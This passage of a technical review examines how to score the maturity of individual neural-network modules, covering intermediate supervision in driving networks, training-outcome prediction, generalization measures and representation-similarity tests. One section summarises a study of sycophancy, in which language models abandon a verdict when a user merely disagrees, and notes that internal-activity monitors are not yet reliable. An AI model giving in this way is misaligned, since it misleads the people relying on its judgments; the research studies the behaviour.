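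Retraining rules out the explanation that the detector had merely adapted to the old model's errors. The upstream score may also give too little weight to the errors that matter most to the detector. Suppose road and buildings fill 95% of the image and pedestrians 5%. The old model is wrong by 0.5 metres on the background and 0.1 on pedestrians, an average of 0.48. The new one is wrong by 0.1 on the background and 0.4 on pedestrians, an average of about 0.12. The new model's average error is about a quarter of the old one's, but it gives the detector worse information about pedestrians, which the detector has to find. Module scores need to weight errors by their consequences for later modules.

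### Interfaces that people can read

All these corrections require an output for which someone can supply the right answer, such as a list of words or a distance in metres. Nobody can do this for the 729 vectors that a vision encoder passes to a projector, because they contain too many numbers and have no unique right values.

Intermediate supervision can give an inner module an output that people can read. The developer attaches a small extra head to the module, as in BEVFormer v2, and trains the head, usually together with the module, to predict something that people can annotate. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang et al., 2023) describes UniAD, a driving network in which each module has its own target. Its successive modules track other road users, map the lanes, forecast movements, predict which space will be occupied and plan a route. When the planned route is bad, a developer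 can check whether the tracked vehicles or the forecasts were already wrong.

Such targets need not reduce accuracy. *Training Deep Architectures Without End-to-End Backpropagation* (Duan and Príncipe, 2021) surveys methods that train each module only on a local objective, such as the loss of an auxiliary classifier that the developer later discards. VGG-11, an image classifier, reached 67.6% accuracy on ImageNet when one of these methods was used to train it in three-layer modules, against 67.9% with ordinary training. These results are for image classification and may not hold for driving.

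However, if the extra head puts the box for a car in the wrong lane, a person can correct the box, but the next module may never receive it. In UniAD, much of what passes between modules is feature vectors, from which the boxes and paths are decoded separately, so correcting a decoded box changes nothing downstream. For a valid test, the next module must take the readable quantity as input, or the experimenter must find features that correspond to the corrected box. Passing on only boxes makes the test easy but discards information they don't contain, such as a pedestrian's gaze or a cyclist's raised arm.

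## Do internal scores predict anything that the loss curve does not?

Some internal scores predict things that the loss curve does not, but the improvement ranges from negligible to moderate. Measures that perform well on average often fail under particular changes. Most of the evidence concerns whole networks, so it doesn't establish that any score can measure the state of one module.

### Forecasting how a training run will end

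The most direct test is Naik, Nguyen and Singh's *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (2026). They trained 23,788 small image classifiers for up to 15 epochs each and tried to predict each one's final test accuracy from its first five epochs. The runs covered three architectures (ResNet-18, a small convolutional network and a fully connected network) and two datasets, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). They also varied in learning rate, batch size, weight decay and use of batch normalization.

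Developers already watch the loss and the training accuracy. Naik and colleagues added two internal signals. Weight-norm growth is the proportional change, since the start of training, in the length of the vector of all the network's weights. The gradient signal-to-noise ratio measures how consistently successive batches push a weight in the same direction. For each sampled weight it is

|mean gradient| / standard deviation of the gradient

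over up to 40 batches in an epoch, and the signal is the average over the sampled weights. A weight with gradients of 3, 2 and 1 has a ratio of about 2.4, while one with gradients of 3, −1 and −2 has a ratio of 0.

The main comparison used two predictors of the same kind. One received only the loss and accuracy curves, and the other received the curves and the two internal signals. The table gives the increase in R², the share of the variation in final accuracy that a predictor accounts for:

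| Network and data | Increase in R² | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.060 | 0.052 to 0.069 |
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 0.033 | 0.027 to 0.039 |
| Fully connected network, CIFAR-10 | 0.010 | 0.008 to 0.012 |
| ResNet-18, Fashion-MNIST | 0.030 | 0.020 to 0.040 |
| Small convolutional network, Fashion-MNIST | 0.012 | 0.004 to 0.019 |
| Fully connected network, Fashion-MNIST | 0.005 | 0.002 to 0.007 |

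The internal signals improved prediction in all six cases, but Naik and colleagues acknowledge that the smallest gain is too small to matter in practice. Gains tended to be smallest where prediction was already almost perfect.

Even the larger gains may overstate the benefit of the internal signals, because neither predictor had the training settings as inputs. Weight growth depends heavily on the learning rate, and gradient noise on the batch size, so the signals may have helped partly by reflecting settings that a developer already knows. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, adding the internal signals to the curves reduced the average error by 2.6 percentage points, while adding the four settings instead reduced it by about 3.5, from 7.5 to 4.0. The paper claims that the signals still help once the settings are known, but the comparison it cites did not include the settings.

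The choice of runs also affects the results. After a first round of runs with widely spread settings, the team estimated which settings would make training fail, then chose about half of the second round's settings from near the boundary between success and failure. This avoided a test of only obvious cases, but it means the error rates don't apply to an ordinary search over settings. It may also have made prediction easier, since many test runs had nearly the same settings as runs used to build the predictor.

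With all the information combined, predictions for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 were off by an average of 3.2 points. That is accurate enough to spot a run that will fail, but not to choose between two checkpoints a point apart. The two signals also pool weights from the whole network, so they cannot identify a weak module. The study's only single-layer measurement, the share of inactive units just before the output, was among the least useful inputs, though the team recorded it only once per run.

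### What internal states add to behaviour

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) compares internal states with a different baseline, the model's own earlier behaviour. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give in to a user who offers an opinion but no new evidence. Huang and Cai showed models 240 short moral accounts and wrote the model's first verdict themselves, either "wrong" or "acceptable". The user then either disagreed or made a neutral remark. For each account, Huang and Cai measured how much more readily the model abandoned the verdict after disagreement than after the neutral remark.

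They did this for 741 checkpoints from 30 model histories. They then tried to predict, from an earlier checkpoint, which accounts would make the released model give in most. Their predictor started with the checkpoint's responses without pressure, then added its responses under pressure, and finally its internal states at three-quarters of the network's depth. The gain from internal states is

(error with behaviour − error with behaviour and states) / error with unpressured responses alone

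where all errors are squared errors on accounts kept out of the fitting. For example, if unpressured responses alone leave an error of 100, adding responses under pressure reduces it to 60, and adding internal states reduces it to 40, the gain from the states is 0.20.

Adding internal states produced the largest gain, 0.26, when the earlier checkpoint came from a sibling of a 32-billion-weight OLMo-3 model (a model trained from the same base by a different route). For the 7-billion-weight models, a sibling's states added at most 0.03. States from a model's own checkpoint after preference training added at most 0.02, because that checkpoint already behaved almost like the released model. For four of the five released models, adding internal states did not change the ranking of the sources.

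Huang and Cai also included a control that tests of maturity scores should use. They repeated the procedure with the internal states of eight unrelated models, whose gains reached between 0.03 and 0.11, depending on the target. These gains cannot come from a shared training history. They probably reflect the content of the accounts, which any capable model's features describe. The gain of 0.26 is clearly above this level, but the gains from the base models are not.

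Companies such as Anthropic already monitor their models' internal activity to detect unwanted behaviour, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) states that Anthropic's monitors are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### Measures that succeed on average and fail in particular cases

Researchers have tested internal scores most extensively as generalization measures, which are numbers computed without test data that are supposed to indicate how much worse a network does on new examples than on its training examples. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) compared about 40 measures on more than 10,000 convolutional networks. Training stopped at the same loss for every network, so a measure that predicted differences in generalization had to capture something that the final training loss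 did not.

They scored each measure by whether it put pairs of networks in the right order:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

Ranking the networks by number of layers alone, with ties broken at random, would have scored 0.362 on this test, which corresponds to about 68% of pairs in the right order. This is the same problem as with the epoch baseline, but with depth in place of training time.

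Jiang and colleagues therefore also compared networks that differed in only one of seven settings at a time, and averaged the seven results. If the depth-only measure ordered every change in depth correctly and did no better than chance on the other six settings, it would score 1/7, or 0.14. It scored 0.11. Measures of sharpness, which is how fast the loss rises when the weights change slightly, did best overall. Many measures based on the size of the weights tended to predict the wrong direction. Training speed was also useful in some cases, but a developer can read that from the loss curve.

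A measure's average accuracy can hide failures. Suppose a measure is always right about nine kinds of change and always wrong about a tenth kind. It is right 90% of the time on average, but useless to a developer who makes the tenth kind of change. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) looked for such failures in 1.6 million comparisons of 24 measures. For every measure, it found at least one change of settings where the measure wrongly predicted, with every random seed, whether generalization would improve or worsen.

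This standard is severe, and a measure that fails it may still be useful within a limited range. Most of the measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, for example, but nearly all failed to predict the effect of changes in depth. Dziugaite and colleagues also discarded comparisons in which the difference between networks was no larger than the noise from random seeds, which left only 328 of the 4,000 comparisons between networks of different widths. If they had kept the rest, much of a measure's score on width would have been due to chance.

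These measures describe whole networks. *In Search of Probeable Generalization Measures* (Jaegerman, Damouni and colleagues, 2021) compares measures that can be computed for individual layers, but its aim is still to explain how well the whole network generalises.

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, found further instability in the path norm, which combines the products of weights along every route from input to output. They trained ResNet-50 on Fashion-MNIST with different optimizers and learning rates. The path norm was about 100,000 with one optimizer, about 0.1 with another at the same learning rate, and at least 100,000 with the second optimizer at a lower rate, yet the test error barely changed. After the network had learned every training example, the path norm kept rising in one setup and slowly fell in another, so neither a rise nor a fall is a reliable sign of progress.

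### No similarity measure is best throughout

Some maturity scores compare a module with a reference, such as its own final state or a better network. These scores depend on a similarity measure that is sensitive to important differences but not to harmless ones. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) tested similarity measures for both properties on BERT.

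To test whether the measures respond to important differences, they deleted directions from the last layer's features, starting with those that varied least. They counted the damage as detected once a measure gave a larger distance between the damaged and original features than it usually gives between the features of two networks trained with different seeds. Before any deletion, a probe classified film reviews as positive or negative with 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

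| Similarity measure | Directions deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |

Procrustes rotates one set of features to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining distance. PWCCA, a weighted version of the correlation method in SVCCA, was the most sensitive of the three measures but did badly on harmless differences. It rated layer 7 of one BERT model as further from layer 7 of another with a different seed than from any other layer of the same model. CKA handled differences in seed better but missed most of the damage.

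*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a larger benchmark, compared 24 similarity measures on 14 network designs. Three of its six tests use groups of networks with a known difference in training, such as random labels or an added cue that gives away the answer. A measure does well on these tests if it rates networks in the same group as more similar than networks in different groups. No measure was best throughout. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image networks and eleventh for networks that process graphs.

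A high overall rank did not guarantee success on a particular test either. CKA scored a perfect 1.00 at distinguishing ResNet-18 networks by the reliability of the added cue, but only 0.38 for BERT on film reviews. In the three cases the paper reports in detail, no measure had a correlation above 0.42 with differences in accuracy. These low correlations are weaker evidence against the measures, because the networks in that test differed only in their seeds, so there may have been little difference to detect.

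Later studies support choosing a measure to suit the purpose. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) ranks measures by how well they separate families of models, but a measure that does this well may be a poor maturity score because it responds strongly to architecture. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) finds that a combination of measures recovers known groups of models better than any single one. But the combined score doesn't show which property of the features differs, so the individual measures are still needed.

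A network can also be good without resembling another good network. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) found that very similar features almost always supported similar accuracy, but dissimilar features often did too. This is another reason to distrust grades based on resemblance, such as FMQS.

### What a maturity score should have to pass

These results suggest five tests for a maturity score. If any test is skipped, the score may look good for reasons unrelated to the module's state.

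**New runs, seeds and architectures.** A score tested on the checkpoints used to build it may work only on those checkpoints, which may be true of FMCE-Net. Naik and colleagues applied their predictors to other networks without retraining them. The rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was at least 0.89 between the two convolutional designs, but only 0.60 from ResNet-18 to the fully connected network on CIFAR-10. The ResNet-18 predictor built on CIFAR-10 had an average error of 31.3 points on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 3.8 for a predictor built on Fashion-MNIST. Much of that error arose because accuracies are typically higher on Fashion-MNIST, so a score can rank runs reasonably well on new data while its absolute values are badly wrong. The study never repeated the same settings with a different seed, so it could not measure the effect of seeds separately.

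An internal score may only be tracking training time, as BEV-IFME's grades may have done. To check for this, the evaluator should first predict the outcome from the epoch number, the loss and the training settings, then test whether adding the score reduces the prediction error on new runs. The outcome should be specific to the module, such as the accuracy of a new head trained on its frozen features, rather than the whole network's accuracy.

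**Planted defects in one known module.** In ordinary training, all the modules tend to improve together, so a score that tracks the whole network can be mistaken for a measure of one module. Undertraining one module on purpose, as suggested earlier for BEVFormer, would distinguish the two. The defects should vary in size, because a score that detects only severe damage, as CKA did in BERT, will miss slight undertraining. Deleting directions is easy to control but may not resemble undertraining, so the test should include modules that were trained for less time.

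**A score should stay the same under changes that leave the network's function intact.** Otherwise, a difference in scale can look like a difference in quality. Zhang and Louis prove that some networks with normalization layers can train in two ways that give identical outputs at every step, although the weights grow far larger in one of them. Any score that depends on the size of the weights will then differ between two networks that do the same thing. But stability is not enough, since the number of weights in a module is also stable and contains no information about the module's training.

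This requirement has one exception. The two-feature networks described earlier had identical outputs but would respond very differently to further training. A score meant to measure room for improvement is allowed to distinguish them, as long as it correctly predicts which one will improve more.

An evaluation should test what happens when the score is optimised, because a score can track quality in ordinary training but stop doing so once training aims to raise it. The constant feature map that could satisfy FMCE-Net is an extreme example. Picking the highest-scoring of many checkpoints causes a milder form of the same problem, because it favours checkpoints whose scores are too high by luck.

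The result of such a check can be ambiguous. Jiang and colleagues point out that optimising a good measure may bring no improvement, either because the extra objective makes training harder or because ordinary training already has the same effect. An improvement is also hard to interpret, as it was when FMQS was used as a loss. Training a new head on the frozen module is more informative. If the score has risen but the new head does no better, the score no longer measures what the module provides.
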